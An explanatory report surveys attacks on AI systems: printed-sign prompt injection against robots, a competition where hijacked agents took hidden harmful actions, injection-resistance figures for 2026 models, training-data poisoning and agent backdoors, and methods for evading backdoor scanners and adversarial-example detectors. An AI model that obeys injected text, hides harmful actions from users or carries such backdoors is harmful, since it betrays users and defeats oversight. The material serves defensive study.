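UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* describes a two-stage attack. The attack first uses a language model to search for wording that the target is likely to follow, then adjusts the text's position, colour and size. According to the same source, the wording mattered more, but the appearance could decide whether an attack worked.

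The attack succeeded in up to 95.5% of cases against drones tracking an object, 81.8% against driving models and 68.1% against drones looking for a place to land. The drone tests used realistic simulators. The driving tests used photographs of real roads, and no car acted on the models' decisions. The targets were OpenAI's GPT-4o and an open model called InternVL. Both are old by the standards of late 2026, and the attack may succeed more or less often against newer models.

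The researchers also printed the signs and placed them around a small robotic car driving itself through the corridors of a university building. The signs overrode its navigation in both good and bad light. This shows that the commands still work after printing and photographing, a process that ruined many of the pixel patterns in earlier physical attacks. That is less surprising for words, since people design lettering to be legible from a distance. But a small car in a corridor operates in very different conditions from a production car on a road, and the researchers had not yet tested the attack in heavy rain.

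Passers-by can also read a written command, unlike a faint pattern, and might remove it. The attack worked in English, Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of English and Spanish, so an attacker might choose a language that few people nearby can read.

### A competition in which the attack had to stay hidden

Much better evidence about software agents comes from a competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026. The security company Gray Swan hosted it on one of its platforms, with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several model developers as partners. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

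In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools such as a mailbox or a shopping system. In 15, it worked on software, and in the other eight it operated a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. In each scenario, the participant could insert text in one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as a product review, a comment in a program or an advertisement beside a web page. The harmful action was always close to the agent's real task. For instance, the participant might try to make an agent that was fixing a bug insert a security hole into the same program.

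Participants also had to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final reply. This requirement is realistic because users tend to read only that reply. Most products let them inspect a log of the agent's actions, but the logs are long. An automated test checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in 34 of the scenarios a language model judged whether the reply met conditions such as not revealing that action.

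The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates would be higher if attacks did not also have to stay hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those passed the second check, for concealment. About a quarter of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed it, which implies that the model took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

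In other ways, the rules favoured the attacker. Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real stranger writing to company D wouldn't know that there was a contract deadline or how the assistant's tools refer to that email. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks.

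That description is too strong, because the rates average over all attempts, including first drafts and beginners' efforts. Participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and the rest counted as failures. Of the submitted attempts, 12.8% succeeded. A skilled attacker who uses only their best text could do considerably better than the published rates.

Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore use the most resistant model they have access to much like a surrogate model, because attacks that work on it will probably work on the others.

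One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the whole situation as a simulation. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness is in something the models share, such as their training to follow instructions. A model's general ability had little to do with how well it resisted attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

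### Progress during 2026

Models became considerably harder to hijack over the following months, at least by known attacks. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. VentureBeat reports that, without extra safeguards, attacks on agents that use a web browser succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in May. The rate for Claude Opus 5 was 3.7%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. When software scanned incoming text and blocked risky actions, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios.

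Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, which gives the attacker up to 15 attempts. On the version that The Decoder describes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic reports these results for the larger version:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
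|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison appears in Anthropic's own document, but Gray Swan ran the tests. Google's models have improved too. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

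OpenAI uses its own tests, so its figures aren't comparable with these. In August, direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect ones 3.77%, TechRepublic reports. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so 0.01% and 2.87% succeeded, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Indirect attacks may work more often partly because an agent can't simply disregard what its tools return, such as the contents of the mailbox, which it needs to do its job.

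Newer models are already replacing these. Anthropic, for example, replaced Fable 5.1 in November, as it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### One attempt and two hundred

A rate per attempt is the chance that one malicious message works. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, and the chance of that depends on how the weaknesses are spread. If there are $m$ scenarios, and a single attempt in scenario $i$ works with probability $p_i$, the average chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

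$$P(k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[1 - (1 - p_i)^k\Big]$$

The same average success rate per attempt can describe an assistant with a few serious flaws or one that is slightly weak everywhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that company D's assistant does ten kinds of task. An attack works half the time in two of them and never in the other eight, so the average rate per attempt is 10%. After 15 attempts at each task, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in only the two weak ones, or 20% of the tasks. If every task instead had a 10% chance per attempt, the attacker would be expected to succeed in about 79% of them after 15 attempts at each.

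Actual results show some of each. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With an equal chance of 17.8% in every scenario, success within 200 attempts would have been practically certain. Some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. (The 78.6% is what 11 broken scenarios out of 14 would give, and 14 is the number in Anthropic's later tests of this kind.)

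A company can publish an attack success rate per attempt or per scenario, and the two can be very different. In September, attackers made 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 in 14 computer-use scenarios and succeeded once in each of two scenarios. That is a success rate of 0.07% per attempt or 14% per scenario.

Anthropic points out that an attacker could send the same email to a thousand inboxes rather than target one person repeatedly. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of working, one will work on average, even if the attempts aren't independent. This helps an attacker who wants anybody's private messages, but it is much less useful to one who wants a particular employee to miss a particular deadline.

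### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a model

Opus 5 went from 2.0% on Gray Swan's smaller benchmark to 4.8% on the larger one, and Fable 5 went from 2.8% to 6.5%. The newer attacks were probably better, so these increases don't mean that the models got worse. Anthropic also changed the test setup so that some requests went to an older model, but Fable 5 did no worse on those requests.

A fixed set of test attacks contains only those that somebody thought of before the test. A patient attacker sees which attacks fail and writes new ones, as the Go programs did when they found new ring shapes after each repair to KataGo. Developers can also train their models on known attacks, and Dziemian and colleagues share attack data with them for that purpose. A model could then do well on a benchmark partly because it has learned to recognise the kind of attack the benchmark uses.

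Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, an attack program from Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. Gray Swan trains it against earlier Claude models on the same scenarios as in the test. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1. Testers, rather than Shade, developed the browser attacks, originally against an older model, Opus 4.7.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
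|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser, attacks developed on Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The two coding rows use the same model and the same 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, which raised the success rate from 9% to 57%. Against Opus 5, the rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. In February, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempted attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, a result that evidently depended heavily on the attacker.

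Anthropic runs a filter on Fable 5.1 that passes requests it flags as related to hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. All of the stronger attacker's successes came from requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may be far more resistant than the combined rate of 57% suggests, but the filter may also have diverted the most aggressive attacks and left it with the easier ones. The combined rate is the relevant one for customers, because they use the filter and both models together.

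Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a stress test rather than a forecast. That attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection if they try 200 times. These are fair reasons not to read 57% as the risk to an ordinary user. They apply less to widely used coding agents, because an attacker can install the same product and practise on their own computer, much as Skylight did with Cylance's antivirus program.

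## Training data and pretrained models obtained from others

Training data affects a model for longer than an input does. A stranger's email can mislead company D's assistant only while the email is in the model's input, unless the assistant has saved a note about it. But a developer who collects a web page copies it into the training environment, and training adjusts the model's parameters to fit it. If the page's owner later repairs the page, the developer's copy and the model stay the same.

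Altered training data can affect every copy of a model, whereas an altered input, such as a sticker on a sign, affects only one decision or a few. Herpig adds that the flaw can spread through *transfer learning*, in which a developer trains a finished model a little more for a new task. The second developer may inherit a flaw from data they have never seen.

The attacker has to act long before seeing any result and can't be sure that anyone will collect the altered material. Most early research on poisoning ignored this problem and assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to get altered material into datasets that people use.

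### Buying an expired web domain

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with a caption for each, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage their maintainers from distributing the images themselves. Anyone who wants to train on such a dataset downloads the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the list was published.

Some owners of the websites that host a dataset's images let their domain names expire. An attacker can buy an expired domain and put a different picture at the old address, so everyone who later downloads the dataset gets the new picture with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning* because the dataset's maintainer and later users see different things at the same address.

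When a dataset is a list of web addresses, an attacker can control some of its pictures by buying expired domains on the list. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million pictures. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones can be vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures for under $1,000, because its maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect the addresses and some domains had already expired.

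The attacker can't change the captions, so the researchers tested whether an attack could work by changing only the pictures. They picked captions whose pictures were hosted on domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total, replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, and trained a model on it. The model then gave a chosen image the wrong label in 60% of attempts, although they had replaced only 0.00025% of the pictures.

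They also bought six expired domains from each dataset, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that somebody had already used the attack and found none.

### Editing Wikipedia at the right moment

The second route works on pages that the attacker can change only briefly. Developers usually download snapshots of Wikipedia, which it makes on the 1st and 20th of each month, and a bad edit that gets into a snapshot stays there even if a volunteer removes it from the site a minute later. A vandal would have little chance of reaching a developer who downloaded the live page, because volunteers undo about half of all bad edits to the English Wikipedia within about five minutes.

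Making a snapshot takes nearly a day, and the software goes through the articles in the same order and at almost the same pace each time. Carlini and colleagues could therefore predict when it would reach most articles to within about 30 minutes. To allow for measurement uncertainty, they assumed that an attacker could predict this only to within an hour. About a third of the bad edits that volunteers undo last longer than an hour.

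From this they estimated that an attacker could poison at least 6.5% of English articles. In practice, Wikipedia would block the attacker's accounts long before they edited that many, so the figure is more useful as the chance that one well-timed edit gets into the snapshot. Someone who tried 100 articles could expect to succeed with six or seven. Across 35 other language editions, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%, mostly because smaller editions have more predictable snapshots. The researchers based these estimates on past edits and made none themselves.

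### What dataset keepers have changed

A simple technical remedy for split-view poisoning is for the dataset's maintainer to publish a *cryptographic hash* of each picture with its address. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. The downloading software discards any picture whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes, and the researchers added hash checking as an option in the most popular download tool. Three datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

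Checking hashes discards a lot of good data because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A developer who discarded the mismatches would lose about 60% of the pictures still available, nearly all of which are presumably harmless.

For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed adding articles to each snapshot in random order, or holding the snapshot for a day so that it could include volunteers' corrections. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

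Neither remedy helps if the material was already malicious when the dataset's maintainer first collected it. A hash confirms that a page has not changed from an earlier version, but a general crawl of the web has no trusted earlier version to compare with. An attacker can publish poisoned pages and wait for a crawler to collect them.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported the largest experiment up to then on how many poisoned pages an attacker would need. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

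Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, then had a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. The attack was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested.

The larger models were trained on far more clean text, so the same 250 documents made up a much smaller share of their training data. The last column, calculated from the dataset sizes, shows how many documents the attacker would have needed if the share had to stay the same as for the smallest model.

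| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, a developer could dilute the poison by collecting more text. Poisoning a model trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) would then take more than 300,000 documents. But if a fixed number is enough, collecting more text doesn't protect the model and gives an attacker more places to put the 250 poisoned documents. Nobody has shown that a fixed number is still enough for models with more than 13 billion parameters.

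The planted behaviour was also very narrow. Gibberish is a nuisance, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data for two other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German, and the other, planted during fine-tuning (extra training on a smaller set of examples), made a model comply with harmful requests. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

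Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited less by the number of documents than by the difficulty of getting any particular page into the training data, because an attacker who could guarantee one page could always make it longer. Anthropic also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data. This advantage helps little unless the defender can find 250 documents that make up less than two millionths of the text.

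### Whether the backdoor survives later training

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more harmful backdoor, designed to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The researchers trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands.

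They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which the user's own request might contain. The table gives the share of prompts on which the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
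| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These results come from poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as a manual might. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent were much less effective (3.2% and 0% on the largest model). The prose documents are also harder for defenders to filter out than the fake conversations. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

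But 0.1% of the training text was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 poisoned documents, with the rare string and the largest model, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in a matching run at the full 0.1%. Ten times as many documents as in the 2025 study had only a weak effect. An attacker seems to need far more poisoned documents to cause a harmful action that has to survive further training than to cause gibberish measured before that training, at least in models this small.

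Later training sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences disabled a backdoor that the researchers had planted during fine-tuning. The same kind of training barely affected a backdoor in agents, whose highest success rate went from 92.0% to 91.3%, possibly because the preference data didn't cover the commands involved. The first backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, which preference training directly discourages.

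### Code in the file and behaviour in the weights

Suppose company A downloads a recogniser from a public library instead of training its own. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the company then has two separate things to worry about, the model's code and its *weights* (another name for its parameters).

An attacker can hide malicious code in a model file so that it runs as soon as someone loads the model. This is ordinary malware, and malware scanners can look for it because the code has to be somewhere in the file.

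A backdoor in the weights contains no program to find, and the weights look much like those of any other model. As with the yellow square, testing reveals the backdoor only if an input happens to contain the trigger. If one ordinary input in a million contains it, a tester who tries 10,000 of them has a 1% chance of seeing the bad behaviour.

The attacker can also choose a trigger that won't occur until after testing. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a downloadable agent that behaves normally until the system date reaches 2026, when it also starts sending out the user's credentials. Thorough testing in 2025 would have found nothing wrong.

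### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better tests can't always find backdoors in models obtained from others. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find.

Their example is a bank that pays another firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm returns a model $\tilde{h}$ and keeps a secret key $k$. With the key, it can turn any application $x$ into a nearly identical one, $x'$, that gets the opposite answer:

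$$x' = \text{Activate}(x, k), \qquad \tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure without the key can distinguish $\tilde{h}$ from the model that honest training would have produced.

The first construction uses a *digital signature*, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone can check. The firm adds a check to the model that treats most of the application as the message and some insignificant digits, such as the pence in the loan amount, as the signature. If the signature is valid, the model reverses its answer; otherwise it gives its normal answer. The firm can then sell applicants the right digits. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the models with and without the check differ.

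This works for any classifier, and the only cryptographic assumption it needs is the standard one that secure signatures exist. But the guarantee holds only if the bank can do no more than send inputs to the model and read the answers. A bank that examines the weights might see the signature check.

A second pair of constructions resists detection by a tester who has the weights and the training data. Here the firm runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the program's random numbers. The proofs cover two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer, both of which use randomly chosen features. They assume that certain mathematical problems, some of them already used in cryptography, are too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve.

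Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions, which is broader than what they proved. They did not prove this for a tester who can inspect a large modern network, and their attacker is the trainer rather than a stranger who publishes web pages. They suspect that backdoors planted through poisoned data can be detected. Company A should still take the result seriously if it buys access to a model on somebody else's server, because it would then be in the same position as the bank.

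*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what poisoning can hide. If an attacker teaches a model to recognise triggers using 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 examples of the same kind can repeat the training and get a model that recognises the triggers about as well. A rule too complicated for the defender to learn this way would also have been too complicated for the attacked model. The proof applies to backdoors that enter only through the training labels, and the defender needs examples of the trigger to start with, perhaps from investigating an incident. The proof doesn't help company A notice that a downloaded model has a backdoor.

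### What scanners can find

Practical results are more encouraging than the theorem, but narrower than a buyer would like. In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models without knowing the trigger. It relies on models memorising parts of their training data. When given only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, a poisoned model often repeats fragments of the data that planted the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments, picks out suspicious phrases and measures their effect on the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer much more predictable.

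The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still raise no false alarms about one time in 18. The false-alarm rate matters for a public library where nearly every model is clean. The scanner also needs the model's weights, and is worse at detecting backdoors whose output varies, such as those that produce insecure code.

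Many backdoors are imprecise, which helps the scanner. Microsoft found that part of a trigger is often enough to set one off, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different words sometimes work too. But in Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiments, phrases that resembled the trigger generally had no effect, and an attacker who knows about the scanner could deliberately train a backdoor to be this precise.

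Other methods may give an investigator a lead without finding the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows that a model's internal activity separates triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly when the trigger is already known, but Company A doesn't know of any trigger in a model it has just downloaded.

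### A photographer who spoils her own pictures

Suppose a photographer finds that developers are training image models on her work without a licence. She adds a faint pattern to the pictures on her website so that a model trained on them will learn to imitate her style badly. This is by definition poisoning, and like someone who buys an expired domain, she does it from outside the training and deployment environments.

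Putting the two together still seems odd, because the photographer owns the pictures and developers who license her work could get clean copies. Herpig uses the word "attack" without judgement, and points out that people may have legitimate reasons to attack a model, such as escaping face recognition by a repressive government. In this sense the photographer is an attacker, and whether she is in the wrong is a separate question. This usage is sensible for security purposes, because the developer's model has the same fault regardless of who was in the right.

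The need for secrecy distinguishes the domain buyer from the photographer better than ownership does. The photographer can announce on her website that she has altered the pictures, and developers who believe her will leave them out, as she wanted. The domain buyer's attack fails if developers find out about it. A hash check has a similar effect because it discards both her altered pictures and the domain buyer's, but only the domain buyer loses anything.

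Her case gets weaker as the damage spreads beyond her own work. Anthropic mentions that someone could make models unusable on particular websites' content by adding a trigger that causes them to output gibberish. A publisher might see that as a fair way to keep models off its articles. But once a model has learned the trigger, anybody can copy it into a rival's website or a stranger's email, and the people who get gibberish may never have used the publisher's work.

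## Why outside attacks are hard to detect

Spelled out, Herpig's argument that outside attacks are harder to detect runs as follows:

1. A defender can place safeguards only where they have control.
2. Inputs such as road signs, emails and vendors' photographs originate elsewhere.
3. When an altered input arrives, nothing about it need show that somebody has altered it.
4. An attack from outside is therefore harder to detect before it does harm.

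The argument depends on a third step that Herpig doesn't spell out, which is that altered inputs don't always look different from clean ones. If they always did, the defender could catch them by checking everything on arrival.

The argument is most convincing about an attacker's preparations. An access alarm or a log might reveal someone breaking into company A's server to change photographs, but it wouldn't reveal someone putting a sticker on a road sign, because that doesn't involve company A's computers.

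### What a defender can check on arrival

Every outside input passes through something the defender controls before it reaches the model. Company A controls the software behind the car's camera, and company D's software handles each email before the assistant reads it. Both companies can therefore inspect every input.

A developer can use a published hash to detect changes to a picture, even one on a stranger's server. But this requires a trustworthy record of the original, which most inputs, such as an email from a stranger, don't have.

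The defender also doesn't see the tampering itself. A car's camera records a road sign as it is now, not the person who climbed the pole and altered it last night. The defender may also have little time to inspect the input. A developer can spend weeks examining photographs from a vendor, but a car approaching a sign has only seconds.

A passer-by might notice graffiti on a stop sign but would have no reason to think that it affects cars. If they report it anyway, they will probably tell the road authority, and company A may never hear about it.

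Some alterations are invisible to people because they use near-infrared light, which many cameras record. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes a way to use this light to change how an entire traffic sign looks to a camera. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) reports that a simulated 30-centimetre infrared display caused classifiers to mislabel both a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign.

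### Ten detectors that failed

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested whether ten attack detectors could tell altered inputs from clean ones. They considered an attacker unaware of the detector, one who knows how it was trained but can't see its parameters, and one who knows everything about it.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even when the attacker didn't know about them, simply because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector examined the inner layers of an image classifier. Its detection rate fell from 99% on simple attacks to 81% on the stronger ones, and it also flagged 28% of clean pictures.

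An attacker who knows about a detector can treat "attack" as one more label to avoid. Suppose the classifier gives each of its $N$ labels a score $Z(x)_i$, and the detector's score $D(x)$ is positive if it flags the image. Carlini and Wagner combined the two into a single model by adding an extra label with the score

$$G(x)_{N+1} = \big(D(x) + 1\big) \cdot \max_{j} Z(x)_j$$

If the highest ordinary score is 10 and $D$ is 0.2, the extra label scores 12, so the combined model outputs it. If $D$ is −0.2, the extra label scores 8, and the model outputs the ordinary label instead. The attacker searches for a slightly altered image that the combined model gives an ordinary but wrong label, just as they would without a detector. Any such image fools both the classifier and the detector. Getting past the inner-layer detector took changes 34% larger on average, but still too small for a person to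 notice.

Attackers who couldn't see that detector's parameters did nearly as well by training their own detector in the same way and designing attacks against it. On images of handwritten digits, 84% of these attacks also worked against the original detector, and 98% did when the changes to the images were 28% larger.

Some apparent signs of an attack turned out to be quirks of the test images. One detector relied on a real statistical difference between clean and altered digits, but the difference came from the blank border around each digit, which the attack had disturbed and an attacker could leave alone. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border, the difference disappeared. Another detector flagged images whose activations in the network's last hidden layer were untypical of their supposed class. Among the photographs, 80% of the altered versions were more typical by this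 measure than the originals.

One detector still caught 60% of altered images in the first attack that Carlini and Wagner designed against it. They found that they had set up the attack's calculation badly, and a different calculation defeated the detector. A detector may therefore withstand an adaptive attack only because the attack was poorly designed.

Other kinds of defence also failed repeatedly. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adaptive attacks defeated seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference and all thirteen in a later group.

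### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting small changes to an image is not much easier than working out what the image originally showed, at least if computing time doesn't matter.

The proof uses an idea from error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits every 0 as 000 and every 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver gets something like 010, which isn't a valid message, and so knows there is an error. The receiver can correct the error by choosing the nearest valid message, but only if the noise flipped just one digit.

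For images, let $d$ measure how different two images are, for example by the largest change to any pixel. Tramèr's detector is a classifier that can also refuse to answer. It is robust at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the clean image correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$, either refuses or gives the correct label. Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that always answers and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$:

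1. Take an image $\hat{x}$ that an attacker has moved at most $\epsilon/2$ from the clean image $x$.
2. Run the detector. If it gives a label, use that label.
3. If it refuses, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image, $x'$.

The search always finds something, because the clean image is within range and the detector accepts it. And whatever it finds has the correct label, because

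$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

and the detector never accepts a wrong label within $\epsilon$ of the clean image.

Nobody could run this search on a real neural network, because there are far too many images to try. The theorem is still useful for checking claims, since researchers don't know how to make classifiers much more robust by using more computing time on each image. One published detector claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier, however slow, with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30%. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Most of their designers hadn't tested them against adaptive attacks.

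The theorem doesn't rule out detection. It also works in reverse, so a more robust classifier would yield a detector that handles changes twice as large as the classifier can. The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size, the number of neighbouring pixels it changes, doesn't satisfy the inequality used in the proof. Evidence on how hard it is to detect stickers on signs therefore has to come from experiments.

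### Detectors tested in 2025 and 2026

Many recent detectors look for inconsistencies, on the theory that an attacker who falsifies one measurement will struggle to make the others agree with it. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, compare the overlapping views of a simulated car's three cameras, and each camera's view with its previous one. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, check whether two models agree on the same image, one that draws boxes around objects and one that traces their outlines. The detector in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares readings from different kinds of sensors to detect when an attacker has falsified the times of those readings.

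In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) studied drones that follow a person. A patterned umbrella makes the drone misjudge the person's distance and come too close. One detector they tested checks whether the tracked object moves like a pedestrian over ten frames.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train a second network on attacks designed to fool it, and flag an image if this network gives little support to the classifier's answer.

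Some of these papers report the *AUC*, the probability that the detector rates a random altered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

| Detector | Attack not designed for the detector | Attack designed for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and successive frames (Sahu and colleagues) | 100% caught, no false alarms | Not tested |
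| Two models, one image (Chen and colleagues) | AUC up to 0.999 | AUC 0.95 |
| Pedestrian movement (Xie and colleagues) | 60.7% caught | 2.8% caught |
| Second network (Vashagh and Razavi-Far) | Not reported | 21.5% caught at 1% false alarms, 39% at 5% |

The timing detector scored between 0.97 and 0.99 when the falsified times stayed frozen and between 0.88 and 0.92 when the attack came at random. Its designers warn that it may not detect adaptive attacks.

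The perfect score came from the easiest test, in which the detector faced the same three kinds of attack it had trained on and the attackers didn't know about the detector. Sahu and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker would need very precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals. That is a fair point about two of the attacks, but not about the third, which alters the digital image directly.

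The drone result is more worrying because evading the detector weakened the attack so little. Designing the umbrella to keep the movement plausible lowered the attack's effectiveness by at most about ten percentage points, and increased it against one tracking model.

The result for the second network, on CIFAR-10, is low partly because Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their detector by attacking it directly. The detector still did much better than older ones they attacked in the same way. But when they measured the size of the changes differently than in training, 95.6% of attacks got past it, compared with 57% before.

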